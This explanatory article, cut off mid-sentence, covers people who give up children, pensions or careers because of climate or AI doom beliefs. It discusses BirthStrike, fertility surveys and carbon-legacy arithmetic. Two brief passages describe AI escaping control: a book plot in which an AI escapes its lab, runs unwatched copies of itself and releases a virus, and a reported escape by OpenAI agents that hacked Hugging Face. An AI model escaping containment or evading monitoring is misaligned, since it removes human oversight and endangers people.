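# Forgoing children, retirement savings and careers because of climate or AI doom beliefs

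## What does it mean to plan a life around an expected catastrophe?

Some people who expect climate collapse or an AI disaster have decided against having children, stopped saving for old age, or left a career or a degree. Blythe Pepino, a British musician who founded the campaign group BirthStrike in late 2018, told CNN (2019) that she really wanted a child but would not have one because she expected an "ecological Armageddon". Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. He has put nothing into his 401(k) retirement account for about ten years because he thinks AI will probably kill everyone before he could use the money (Gioino, 2026).

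### Belief, probability and time

A *doom belief* is the belief that civilisation will probably collapse, or humanity will probably die out, within the lifetime of the believer or their children. Soares holds a doom belief because he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). That figure alone does not make his view a doom belief, but he may still have good reason to change his plans, since people insure their houses against fire at much lower odds.

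People who worry about AI often summarize their fear as a *p(doom)*, the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. It is a personal judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Two people's estimates can be compared only if both say what counts as doom and by when.

A person's *timelines* are their estimate of how soon AI will match or exceed human experts, and timelines are "short" if that estimate is within a few years. Short timelines and a high p(doom) often go together, but neither implies the other. For example, an engineer may expect superhuman AI in 2028 and look forward to it.

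The *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. It can be used to convert a risk over one decade into a risk over a working life. If the rate stays constant at *h*, the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. A 10% risk over ten years is then about 1.05% a year, and a thirty-year-old has a 69% chance of reaching sixty-five without the catastrophe. With a 50% risk over ten years, the rate is 6.7% a year and that chance falls to about 9%. But a constant rate is a simplification, and probably a poor description of what people fear from AI. Someone who assigns the same 50% risk but expects most of the danger in the few years around the arrival of superhuman AI, and relative safety afterwards for survivors, should put their chance of reaching sixty-five well above 9%.

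### Why children, pensions and long training

A person who expects the world to end in fifteen years has no reason to change most of ordinary life, such as paying rent, seeing friends or going to the dentist. Children, pensions and long training are different because they require large sacrifices now for benefits that come over decades. A saver spends less at thirty to have an income after sixty-five. A medical student trains for ten years to practise for thirty. Parents give up much of their sleep, money and working time in the early years, and the child's life, which is most of what is at stake, may last eighty years. If the world ends after fifteen years, people will have made nearly all of these sacrifices but lost most of the benefits.

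Of the three choices, forgoing children can be the hardest to undo. Someone who stopped saving because they expected a catastrophe can start again at forty-five if they turn out to be wrong, though they will have lost years of compound growth. A dropout can often re-enrol. But a woman who has waited until her mid-forties for the world to become safer may no longer be able to conceive. In 2019, a common reading of the previous year's UN climate report was that eleven years remained to prevent catastrophic warming. Josephine Ferorelli, co-founder of the American women's network Conceivable Future, told CNN that year that many women had roughly the same number of reproductive years left.

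### Motives that public debate runs together

People can have at least five different motives for these choices, and those who argue about the choices often have different motives in mind. Pepino has expressed all five.

The simplest motive is prudence about one's own future. Soares's pension looks like a clear case, and Pepino said in Marie Claire's *'This is a life or death situation'* that she worried about how painful it would be to be a mother if civilisation collapsed. The prudent choice depends heavily on the odds, and it is not always to spend the money. Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong, a forum popular with people who fear AI, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* One of the two people who answered pointed out that somebody with an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, when a whole life would lie ahead. Planning for both is called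 *hedging*, which means arranging one's affairs to do tolerably well under several possible futures.

Duty to a possible child is a separate motive, because the person at risk is someone else. Pepino told Marie Claire that she did not want children without some assurance that they would have a "happy, safe and long life". Cody Harrison, another member of BirthStrike, told CNN, "You are gambling with someone else's life." This concern covers the quality of the child's life as well as its length, so two people with identical forecasts can reasonably disagree about whether to have a child. Decisions about retirement saving involve no comparable duty.

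Another reason to change plans is to free up time to help prevent the catastrophe. Pepino told CTV News' *Activists go on birth strike over climate change* that for her personally, the decision not to have children was about putting her time and resources into activism, and she told Marie Claire that with a baby she would find it hard to risk prison for civil disobedience. The same reasoning can lead a student to leave a long degree to work on AI safety. Someone who doesn't expect doom has the same motive if they see a 5% chance of disaster and think a few years of their own work could lower it a little.

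A *birth strike* in the strict sense is a public refusal to have children, made in protest to press governments to act. The strikers' declaration, which appears in Quartz's *These millennials are going on “birth strike” because of climate change*, cites both the ecological crisis and "the current inaction of governing forces" as grounds. If governments met their demands, the strikers could in principle end the strike and have children. Someone who forgoes children out of duty to the child would instead want to know whether the world had become safer. Declining to pay into one's own pension is a feeble protest by comparison, because the missing contributions don't hurt any government.

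Finally, a sacrifice can show conviction. Pepino said that going without children was the "perfect way to get across to others" how grave the situation was, and that she knew it would have an "electric effect in the media". This overlaps with protest, but a protester wants a government to act, while a person showing conviction wants to be believed, perhaps only by friends and family. The sacrifice achieves this only if others know about it and can see that it hurts.

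A sixth motive, which needs no doom belief, is to cut emissions by having fewer children. World Economic Forum's *The next 'climate strike'* (2019) distinguishes people who act on this motive from those who fear a bleak future for their offspring. The argument for having fewer children rests on individual carbon footprints. CTV News cites a 2017 paper from the University of British Columbia which found that having one fewer child saved far more greenhouse gas than giving up meat, flying or a car. Critics could reply that this works too slowly at the scale that matters, since a 2014 study described by both CNN and CTV News found that even a worldwide one-child policy would leave the population in 2100 at about its present size. Pepino agreed with that study and said that BirthStrike's platform was not about reducing population, although some of its members did have emissions in mind. This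 motive has no equivalent among people who fear AI, because having fewer children does not make AI safer.

### A slow catastrophe and a sudden one

The two movements expect very different things to happen. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November, projects 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies, with long-term warming passing 1.5°C, the lower limit in the Paris Agreement, around 2030. If governments kept every promise they have made, including the long-term ones, the projection for 2100 would be 1.9°C. The UN Environment Programme's October projection for current policies was similar, at 2.8°C. The foreword to its report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), emphasizes that the danger of irreversible change rises with each further fraction of a degree above 1.5°C and each further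 year spent above it.

Both bodies take this seriously. Climate Action Tracker calls the consequences of 2.7°C "catastrophic and unbearable", and counts more than 50,000 dead in Europe in the summer of 2026. But the harm builds up over decades and affects some people much more than others. A hazard rate hardly applies, because there is no single event to wait for. The famous eleven years were a deadline for preventing the worst, but are easily mistaken for the time until it arrives. Projections like these are also forecasts of temperature, so a believer in climate doom has to defend separately the claim that 2.7°C would lead to the fall of civilisation.

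Soares fears a catastrophe that would come all at once and kill everyone, regardless of their wealth or where they lived. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fictional AI escapes from its laboratory, runs copies of itself on computers that nobody is watching, and eventually releases a virus. Soares told his interviewer that a real one would probably be quicker. He compared his confidence to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, where he is sure he would lose but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate.

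These differences change which sacrifice makes sense. Most adults who fear climate change can still expect to grow old, and savings would help them cope with heat, expensive food or a forced move, so they have little reason to abandon a pension. They worry more about the next generation, since a child born in 2026 would be seventy-four in 2100. Under a doom belief about AI with short timelines, parent and child would die at the same time, so the parent's retirement is as doubtful as the child's adulthood. This difference probably helps explain why Pepino gave up having a child and Soares gave up a pension, though one example from each side can't establish a pattern.

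Unlike climate change, AI might also turn out very well. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains of the "theological overtones" in a story that offers either the destruction of life on Earth or its salvation. AI could also kill nobody but take most of the jobs. Savings would be worthless after extinction, perhaps unnecessary amid abundance, and very valuable under mass unemployment. The other person who answered Annapurna made a version of this point, arguing that anyone who fears AI will create a permanent underclass has a reason to keep their savings, which could help them stay out of it. So a belief in short timelines is not enough to decide whether to save more or less.

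### The warnings of September 2026

Until recently, mostly researchers and members of a few online forums feared extinction by AI. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had 24.1 million views (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years and that senior staff tended to be more worried (VandeHei and Allen, *Anthropic insiders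 warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

Others had given much the same warning for years. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, reports a colleague's explanation of why this one spread further. OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had recently escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which gave the public a concrete example of AI out of control. People were also already anxious about data centres and jobs. Within a fortnight, The Irish Times asked in the headline of *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) whether to invest in a pension.

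VandeHei and Allen took the warnings seriously but still called them "impossible to validate or appraise". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, valued Coxon's posts as evidence of what people inside the companies think, but flatly rejected extinction by 2030. Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, observed that many of these employees had believed in the danger long before they took the job, and had taken it for that reason. This seems a fair reason to give their warnings less weight. Their agreement is good evidence that the belief is sincere and common in the laboratories, but much weaker evidence that it is true, because they did not reach it independently.

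Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have meanwhile changed quickly. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. The biggest influence on them was an estimate from the evaluation group METR that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster on the team who expected such AI soonest, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already brought forward the dates for an easier milestone, the automation of programming, by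 more than a year. A thirty-year-old who relies on these forecasts to choose a pension or a medical degree is making a thirty-five-year commitment based on dates that have shifted by a year or more twice since January.

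## Who has refused to have children because of climate change, and why?

Stephanie Mills made a lifelong decision not to have children because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong. On 1 June 1969, as valedictorian of Mills College, a women's college in Oakland, California, she told her fellow graduates that the happy future such speeches promise was "a hoax" because people were, in her words, "breeding ourselves out of existence". She said she was sad that the most humane thing she could do was to have no children. According to Sowards's *Commencement, 1969*, she had been influenced by *The Population Bomb*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich's popular 1968 book, which predicted a crowded and hungry planet. She later called her stance "the ecofeminist version of burning a draft card", as quoted in The Journal of Wild Culture's *Stephanie Mills* (2019).

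The mass famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen, but Mills kept to her decision. *True to her cause*, a 2002 profile in the Lawrence Journal-World, describes her at 53, without children, still writing about overpopulation and apparently enjoying a frugal life in rural Michigan.

Mills thought too many births were the problem, so having no children was a small part of the solution as well as a warning. The climate groups that appeared almost fifty years later blamed fossil fuels and governments instead. But they also used the refusal to have children as a warning, and much of their audience assumed that they, like Mills, were objecting to the number of births.

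### Conceivable Future, BirthStrike and the Canadian pledge

Conceivable Future grew out of a 2014 conversation between Josephine Ferorelli and the sociologist Meghan Kallman about whether to have children as the climate changed. Its volunteers host house parties to discuss what Ferorelli calls "the baby question", and contributors record testimonies for its website. It has never been a birth strike. Nobody has to pledge anything, and the group's guide for contributors says there is no right answer. Kallman has said she wants to push back against the idea that having one fewer child counts as political activism. The group's political demand is an end to US fossil fuel subsidies. Roepke (2021) interviewed fourteen people connected with Conceivable Future or BirthStrike for *What to Expect When You're Existential*.

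Blythe Pepino's BirthStrike did ask for a commitment. Soon after meeting her partner Joshua, she felt an "overwhelming urge to create a family with him", she said in a Guardian interview that Gulf Times reprinted. In late 2018 she read the UN climate panel's report on 1.5°C of warming and went to a lecture called "Heading For Extinction: What To Do About It" by Extinction Rebellion, a British group known for blocking bridges. She told Joshua that without the political will to fix the problem "we really don't stand much of a chance". Many of her friends had the same fear but found it too taboo to discuss, so she set up a Facebook group to gauge interest.

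Signers declared their "decision not to bear children". The longer text in CBN's *Scared of the Potential Danger to the Planet* lists some of their common motives, including insecurity about the future, despair at how people treat their habitat and each other, and "channeling time into activism and rebellion". In its angrier manifesto, the group accused the government of steering the country towards "no future", according to Vice's *The Activists Going on Birth Strike to Protest Climate Change*. The group demanded "immediate and radical action" but named no law, target or date.

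The group grew quickly but stayed small. CBN counted about 60 members and Vice about 90. Pepino reported 140 declarations within two weeks of launching, CNN counted more than 330 by June 2019, and Pepino later told CTV News there were more than 450. She estimated that 80% of members were women and admitted that her appeal had mostly reached people like herself, white, English and middle-class. She had given herself five years to do her best for the movement.

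Emma Lim's Canadian pledge attracted far more people. Lim, an 18-year-old student at McGill University in Montreal, said in *No future, no children* that she wanted children "more than almost anything". She launched the pledge on 16 September 2019, with 200 signatures already collected, to coincide with parliament's return, according to Nova Scotia Advocate's *Local activist joins national pledge to not have children* (2019). Three days later, The Washington Times (2019) reported 1,270 signatures. The student newspaper The Tribune soon reported more than 4,000, and by July 2020 the total had passed 10,000.

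Signers promised to stay childless until they were satisfied that the government had "done enough to ensure a safe future". Lim said she wanted a comprehensive plan to keep warming below 1.5°C. This pledge is much closer to a strike than BirthStrike's declaration, because signers specified who must act and what would end their refusal. Signing also required much less sacrifice. An 18-year-old who doesn't plan to have a baby for ten years gives up nothing during that time, whereas Pepino was 33 and already wanted one.

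### How a protest about governments became a story about overpopulation

In March 2019 Pepino appeared on Fox News with Tucker Carlson, a conservative host who rejects mainstream climate science. McMullen gives the fullest account of the interview and its aftermath in *'Too afraid to have kids'*, which she wrote with Katharine Dow after interviewing Pepino several times and reading 164 testimonials from BirthStrike and similar groups. Pepino told Carlson that the group was not trying to stop other people having children, but its members were too afraid to have their own because they expected "civilisation breakdown". Carlson, who had begun gently, asked whether she meant that the species should "commit suicide", and ended by advising her to have children. Pepino described a "violent backlash" online afterwards. She told Marie Claire that she received many tweets from people worried that more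 black and brown babies were being born.

Friendlier media outlets misunderstood her too. The environmental news site EcoWatch ran the headline *‘BirthStrike’ Movement Encourages People to Stop Having Children*. Broadcasters put Pepino on panels with campaigners against overpopulation, and groups that wanted a smaller population wrote offering to collaborate. But BirthStrike's declaration rejected putting population control ahead of changing the system, and expressed solidarity with all parents. In *BABIES DON’T PRODUCE EMISSIONS, OUR SYSTEMS DO*, Pepino blamed the richest 10% of people for the crisis and added that inaction would probably "decimate" the global population in the next century anyway. Her co-leader, the writer Jessica Gaitán Johannesson, recalled that overpopulation was still the headline "we were allocated by default", even after they had explained to the journalist why it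 was wrong.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the misreading. McMullen and Dow, in *Ringing the existential alarm*, argue that the campaign stirred up so many anxieties that people could not "hear" the threat it was about. *Birth Strikes, Climate Responsibility, and Hannah Arendt* (2024) blames a consumer culture that treats climate change as a matter of private choices, a view that the oil company BP encouraged by popularising the "carbon footprint" in the early 2000s. Both may be right, but a simpler explanation might be enough, which is that most readers learned only that some climate activists were refusing to have babies and assumed the reason they had heard most often. The name didn't help, as Pepino later acknowledged. The misreading was also accurate about some members, who had joined to avoid adding emissions and whom Pepino had welcomed.

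Joshua, who worked in humanitarian aid, had warned her before BirthStrike's launch that racist politicians could use its message to justify controlling other people's fertility. In the summer of 2020, after the murder of George Floyd and the Black Lives Matter protests, BirthStrike's leaders concluded it would be "dangerous" to continue. They admitted they had underestimated how powerful the idea of overpopulation was, and called it "a growing form of climate breakdown denial".

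*Population Panic* (Monbiot, 2020) explains why people who worry about the environment can be accused of "denial" if they blame births, since this excuses rich consumers. Before the pandemic, global consumption was growing by 3% a year and population by 1%, but extra people caused less than a third of the growth in consumption because most of them were among the world's poorest, who consume very little.

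Monbiot announced in his column of 26 August that BirthStrike would dissolve the following week. McMullen dates the end to the summer of 2021, but the leaders had taken down the website by the end of August 2020. A support group replaced it, called "Grieving Parenthood in the Climate Crisis: Channeling Loss into Climate Justice" in Patheos' *BirthStrike Movement to Dissolve Next Week*. Pepino had burnt out. She told McMullen and Dow that she still worried BirthStrike's overall effect had been "to amplify populationism", though she thought it had given struggling people a sense of community.

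### Doubt, grief and changing one's mind

Many of the strikers wanted children. Gaitán Johannesson and her partner, Adam Leylange, told Quartz that they had planned to try for a baby in 2018, until the UN report came out that October. Alice Brown, a 25-year-old charity worker from Bristol, had children on her "to-do list for life". She hoped to adopt instead, but she had already been arrested once, for spraying chalk paint on a government building, and worried that her activism could leave her with a criminal record. "I don't know if I'll regret being so public about it one day," she said. Hannah Scott, 23, told the Guardian that she had to bite her tongue whenever a friend announced a pregnancy.

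Men also joined, including Oliver Graves, 25, who told Vice that the likelihood of a safe future for his children would have to "increase dramatically" before he started a family. Lori Day, another member, wondered what would have happened if the mother of Swedish school striker Greta Thunberg had refused to have children because of climate change.

Gaitan Johannesson gives the most candid account in *I'm Concerned There Is No Future*, an essay addressed partly to the child she did not have. She agreed to speak to the Guardian but backed out the next day, blaming the timing and a sore throat. She also withdrew from a documentary whose makers wanted to film the couple with a friend's child. Leylange would ask, "What if this is all alarmist and we're all going to be fine?" Gaitan Johannesson was afraid that people would think her "unbelievably selfish" if she changed her mind, and she and Pepino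 discussed whether doing so would make the danger look less real.

Publicly refusing to have children has a serious drawback, because it gives the person a reason to go on believing the worse forecast. Someone who has privately postponed having a child can respond to better news by having one, but a well-known birth striker who does so may embarrass herself and her cause. Gaitán Johannesson's essay gives 5°C of warming by 2100 as the result of the latest models, nearly twice the current projection of 2.7°C. Pepino told Marie Claire that when she was among musicians she would start to think "Maybe the world is not that bad", and had to keep reading climate science to remind herself that it was. She may have done this out of intellectual honesty or to protect a painful decision from doubt.

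BirthStrike's founders had always accepted that members might change their minds. Pepino called it "a very hopeful act" because political change might give them the chance to do so, and after it closed she had still not ruled out having children. Nobody appears to have checked how many of the several hundred signers later became parents. Their declarations are evidence of fertility intention, meaning what people say about having children, and some signers may have had children since.

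Knowing more about the climate does not seem to settle whether to have children. In 2024 the Guardian contacted 843 scientists who had been senior authors on the UN climate panel's reports since 2018, and 380 replied. Of the 97 women who answered, 17 said they had chosen to have no children or fewer children because of the environmental crisis. But more than half of those contacted did not reply, and scientists whose work had changed their family plans may have been more likely to answer. Most respondents were also over fifty, so they were recalling decisions made decades earlier, when the forecasts were different. The survey is better read as testimony from experts than as an estimate of how expertise affects family size.

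### How much carbon does a child add?

Verena Brunschweiger, a Bavarian schoolteacher described in the World Economic Forum article, loves children but felt unable to justify the climate damage of having one. The strongest support for her position is an estimate by Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas, in the 2017 paper that CTV News cited, that having one fewer child in a developed country saves about 58 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That estimate needs explaining, because it is nearly four times the 15.6 tonnes a year that CNN reports for the average American.

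The answer is that the figure includes the baby's descendants. Wynes and Nicholas took their estimate from Paul Murtaugh and Michael Schlax (2009), who made each parent responsible for half of a child's lifetime emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, an eighth of each great-grandchild's, and so on. Suppose that every person emits *E* tonnes in a lifetime and that every woman has *f* children. The parent's share of the whole line is then

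*E*/2 × (1 + *f*/2 + (*f*/2)² + …) = *E* / (2 − *f*).

If *f* is 1.8, about the American rate in 2017, the total is 5*E*, or five lifetimes of emissions. Half a lifetime of that comes from the child and the rest from later descendants. It takes seven generations to reach half the total. If *f* is 2, the total grows without limit. Murtaugh and Schlax used projected birth rates in a more detailed simulation and got a similar answer for the United States: 9,441 tonnes per child, or 5.7 times the mother's own lifetime emissions. Wynes and Nicholas spread totals like this over the parent's lifetime to get an annual figure, so emissions that would occur over centuries appear as a yearly saving.

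The calculation assumes that people in the distant future will emit as much as people do today. At 15.6 tonnes a year for eighty years, the simple formula gives about 6,200 tonnes. If emissions per person instead fall in a straight line to zero by 2050, a child born in 2026 would emit about 187 tonnes, and grandchildren born after 2050 would add nothing. The parent's share would be 94 tonnes, which is more than 98% lower and equals about six years of an average American's present emissions. Murtaugh and Schlax tested a less drastic decline, and their American figure dropped from 9,441 tonnes to 562.

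Nobody can count on such a decline under current policies, so the true figure for an American child is probably well above 94 tonnes, though there is little reason to expect thousands of tonnes. Most of the difference depends on energy policy, which individual parents don't control.

Counting descendants' emissions also assigns the same emissions to several people. If a man takes a flight, its full emissions count against him, again against his two parents together, and again against his four grandparents together. This is defensible for estimating what would happen if he had never existed. But then nobody should add these "legacies" to ordinary footprints, or rank them beside giving up a car, as if the savings were of the same kind.

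A person can worry about both emissions and collapse, but the emissions argument also becomes weaker the more certain they are that civilisation will collapse. The large figures depend on civilisation continuing for centuries and burning fossil fuels as it does now. Someone who expects collapse within their child's lifetime should expect few descendants and therefore a much smaller carbon legacy.

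### Can a birth strike work as a strike?

When factory workers strike, they lose wages and their employer loses output on the same day. Birth strikers withhold no paid labour, so, as *Birth Strikes, Climate Responsibility, and Hannah Arendt* points out, they lack one of the most effective ways to compel a government to act. They also put little immediate pressure on the state. A striker in her thirties feels the loss at once and may soon be unable to reverse it, but the state loses a worker and taxpayer only about twenty years later and saves money on maternity wards and schools in the meantime. Ministers in 2019 had little reason to fear a shortage of taxpayers in 2040. Mills's comparison with burning a draft card is therefore too generous, because an army is short of a conscript within months.

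BirthStrike also had only a few hundred members worldwide, while British women had roughly 700,000 babies in 2019. Women in several countries debated a birth strike to win the vote in the 1910s, and any such campaign would have faced the same delay before it put pressure on anyone. Iceland's women put more immediate pressure on everyone else in 1975, when they stopped doing paid work, housework and childcare for a day.

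A strike also needs a way to end. A union can end one by accepting an offer, but BirthStrike made no specific demand that a government could meet. Lim did make one, although each signer had to judge alone whether the government had done enough. Long-term warming will probably pass 1.5°C around 2030, when Lim will be about 29, so signers who still want children may have to accept less than she demanded or abandon the pledge.

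A hunger strike is perhaps a better comparison, since the strikers harm themselves and rely on other people's consciences. But a hunger striker visibly weakens within weeks, whereas nobody can tell by looking at a 35-year-old woman without children that she is protesting. The protest therefore depends entirely on the explanation, and BirthStrike lost control of it.

"We're trying to get the information out there," said Pepino, who never expected to win by depriving the state of babies. She was happiest when the group appeared in magazines like *Cosmopolitan*, whose readers she thought still believed that everything was fine. For a group of a few hundred people, it got a lot of publicity, though much of that was for an argument they rejected.

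No government appears to have changed a policy in response to BirthStrike or Lim's pledge. Britain wrote a 2050 net-zero target into law in June 2019, when BirthStrike was getting a lot of attention. The birth strikers can claim very little of the credit, because Extinction Rebellion had spent that spring blocking roads in London and some 10,000 British pupils had walked out of school in February.

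## Does climate worry reduce the number of children people have?

BirthStrike attracted only a few hundred people, but people can decide against having children because of climate change without joining a campaign. Surveys of young people suggest that this could be happening on a large scale. Researchers who followed people for years and counted their births found a much smaller effect, or none, and their evidence deserves more weight. Nobody appears to have comparable birth data for people who fear AI.

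### Young people who say they are hesitant

The most quoted figure comes from a survey in *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021). The survey covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Finland and the United States. Participants answered yes or no to seven negative thoughts that climate change might prompt, such as that the future is frightening. *Hope and Fear*, a later study of Californian adolescents, reports that 39% of participants in the ten-country survey said yes to being hesitant to have children.

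Some of the same researchers repeated the survey in the United States in 2023. *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults* (Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 15,793 people in the same age range. The news site Common Dreams reported that 52.3% of them said they were hesitant to have children.

The rise from 39% to 52.3% doesn't show that hesitation grew. The 39% covers ten countries, while the 52.3% covers only the United States. Lewandowski and colleagues also replaced most of the yes-or-no answers with graded scales and counted even mild agreement, such as "somewhat agree" on a seven-point scale, as agreement. Someone with slight doubts might well have said no in 2021 but been counted as hesitant in 2023.

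Neither team told people before they started that the survey was about climate change, so the samples are unlikely to consist mainly of people who were already worried. Both teams weighted their results to match official population figures, but they recruited from online panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys for rewards, and neither sample represents its whole population. Avaaz, a group that campaigns for government action on climate change, paid for both surveys. Hickman and colleagues say it had no part in their analysis.

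A bigger problem is that "hesitant" is vague. The average participant in the ten-country survey was under 21, and someone who is hesitant at that age could easily have two children by 35. Participants weren't asked how many children they would have wanted in a stable climate. Questions that name climate change and then list only gloomy thoughts also make it easy for people to agree just to express concern. In the American survey, 62.9% agreed that "humanity is doomed", while 72.8% said they were likely to vote for candidates with aggressive climate policies. Many of those who agreed probably meant "doomed" as an expression of dismay or a warning of what would happen if nothing changed, so it would be rash to count them all as holding a doom belief.

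A country can have both widespread climate worry and a high birth rate. Hickman and colleagues found more worry in poorer countries, which generally have higher birth rates. Nigerian women, for example, still have more than four children on average. This doesn't rule out that worry leads some individuals to have fewer children.

### Climate change among other reasons

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a more useful question in 2024, because people could weigh climate change against other reasons. Among American adults under 50 without children, 47% said they were unlikely ever to have any, up from 37% in 2018. When Pew asked this group for their major reasons, 57% said they just didn't want children, 44% wanted to focus on other things, 38% mentioned the state of the world apart from the environment, and 36% said they couldn't afford a child. Concern about the environment,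 including climate change, came fifth at 26%, just ahead of not having found the right partner.

About 12% of childless adults under 50 (26% of 47%) both expected to stay childless and gave the environment as a major reason. Respondents could choose several reasons, though, and someone who doesn't want children, can't afford them and worries about the climate would probably stay childless in a stable climate too. The 12% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share who have given up parenthood because of the environment than to an estimate of it.

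Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and Kit Ling Leong reported much higher levels of concern in 2020. In their survey of 607 Americans aged 27 to 45, about 60% were very or extremely concerned about the carbon footprint of having children, and 96% about the well-being of the children they had, expected or could imagine having (as reported in Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood, 2024, *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?*). Schneider-Mayerson and Leong sought people who were already factoring climate change into their plans for children, so the survey can't show how common these concerns are. But it is good evidence that people with these concerns worry more about what will happen to the child than about the child's emissions.

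In *Climate change, mental health, and reproductive decision-making*, Dillarstone and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research available by July 2022. They screened 446 documents and found thirteen relevant studies, most from rich countries. In twelve of the thirteen, people with stronger concerns about climate change had less favourable attitudes to having children or wanted fewer of them. The evidence is not conclusive, because six of the studies were interviews or analyses of comments, two others used the same survey by Schneider-Mayerson and Leong, and none counted births.

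Most of the motives in the review were already familiar from BirthStrike: fear for the child's future, reluctance to add to overpopulation and consumption, and a wish to save energy for activism. But only two participants in the thirteen studies described publicly refusing to have children as a way of pressing for change. Another motive appeared only in the studies from Zambia and Ethiopia, where people who depended on rain-fed farming said a smaller family would be easier to feed in a drought.

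Not everyone with these concerns wanted fewer children. A few Zambian men wanted more, because children could help work the land when harvests were poor. Some of the Americans Schneider-Mayerson surveyed thought they could improve the world by raising environmentalists, and worried that conservatives would outnumber them if people like themselves stopped having children. Dillarstone and colleagues counted four studies with weaker evidence that climate concern could make people want more children.

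Research outside rich countries is thin. *From conception to care*, a 2025 review, found 33 articles on how the climate crisis affects people's right to have children, only one of them about Africa. The few findings suggest that people weigh climate change against more immediate problems. Young, educated Chinese people in a 2023 study by Fu and colleagues were seriously worried about their future children's lives in a changed climate, but ranked climate change far below family income and the opportunity cost of raising a child. An older study cited by Powdthavee and colleagues found that farmers in Nepal who thought their land had become less productive were more likely to start using contraception. They were responding to damage they could already see rather than to fear of a future collapse.

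*The nexus between environmental concern and future childbearing aspirations among university students*, a 2025 study from Bangladesh, describes Polish research in which worry about climate change weakened people's intention to have children but anxiety about death strengthened it.

### From intentions to births

Fertility intentions are better evidence than hesitation because they reflect what people expect to do. Elena Bastianelli, a demographer at Bocconi University, analysed national surveys of people aged 18 to 40 in Finland, Estonia and Sweden from 2021 and 2022. Population Europe's *Research shows connection between climate worries and peoples' decisions not to have children* summarises her results. People who were very worried about climate change intended to have fewer children, mainly because more of those without children intended to stay childless. The pattern was weaker in Sweden.

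Other studies have found less evidence of a link. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Swedes worry about the environmental consequences of childbearing* describes another Swedish study, in which people widely agreed with environmental arguments for limiting births, but this had no clear connection with the number of children they had or intended to have. The three studies of childbearing intentions in Dillarstone's review had conflicting results. One found lower intentions to have children among Canadian students who worried about pollution and their health, another found no significant link across the European Union, and the third found links that varied between Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic.

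Research from 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled this question. Aran, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied 441 childless people in British Columbia and found that those with more climate anxiety were more likely to be unsure about having children or to intend to have none (*The role of climate change anxiety in shaping childrearing intentions*). *The association between women's climate change anxiety, awareness of maternal–fetal health impacts, and their desire to avoid pregnancy* (2026) reports only a weak relationship between women's climate anxiety and their wish to avoid pregnancy. Ann Berrington and colleagues analysed a large British survey from 2022–23 and found that young adults increasingly intended to remain childless. Environmental concern was not a main cause, though it was modestly linked to the intentions of older millennials.

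Population Europe's summary says that the choice not to have children predicts the outcome "almost perfectly". That seems too strong for people in their early twenties, many of whom have not yet met the person they would have a child with. Plenty of people who want children also never have any, often because they lacked a partner or waited too long. So if climate worry persuades someone to decide against children they would never have had anyway, it changes survey results without lowering the birth rate.

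To find out whether worried people have fewer children, researchers have to measure worry first and then count the children born afterwards. Finland would be a good place to do this because researchers can link surveys to the country's detailed population registers, but nobody appears to have published a study of climate worry that does so. The best evidence comes from two long-running household surveys, one British and one German.

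### The greenest people in Britain

Powdthavee and colleagues used Understanding Society, an annual survey of the same British households. They selected 1,972 people who had no children when interviewers asked about the environment between 2012 and 2014, and looked at who had become a parent six years later. At the start, the women were aged 16 to 40 and the men 16 to 55.

The study measured three things separately: people's habits (such as switching off lights, buying recycled paper, taking the bus instead of driving and flying less), whether they considered their own lifestyle green, and their opinions about climate change, including whether they expected a major environmental disaster soon. It combined the answers for each into a single score.

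About 24% of the sample had a child within the six years. People whose habits were one standard deviation greener than average (greener than roughly five-sixths of the sample) had about a 21.5% chance, which is 2.5 percentage points, or about a tenth, lower.

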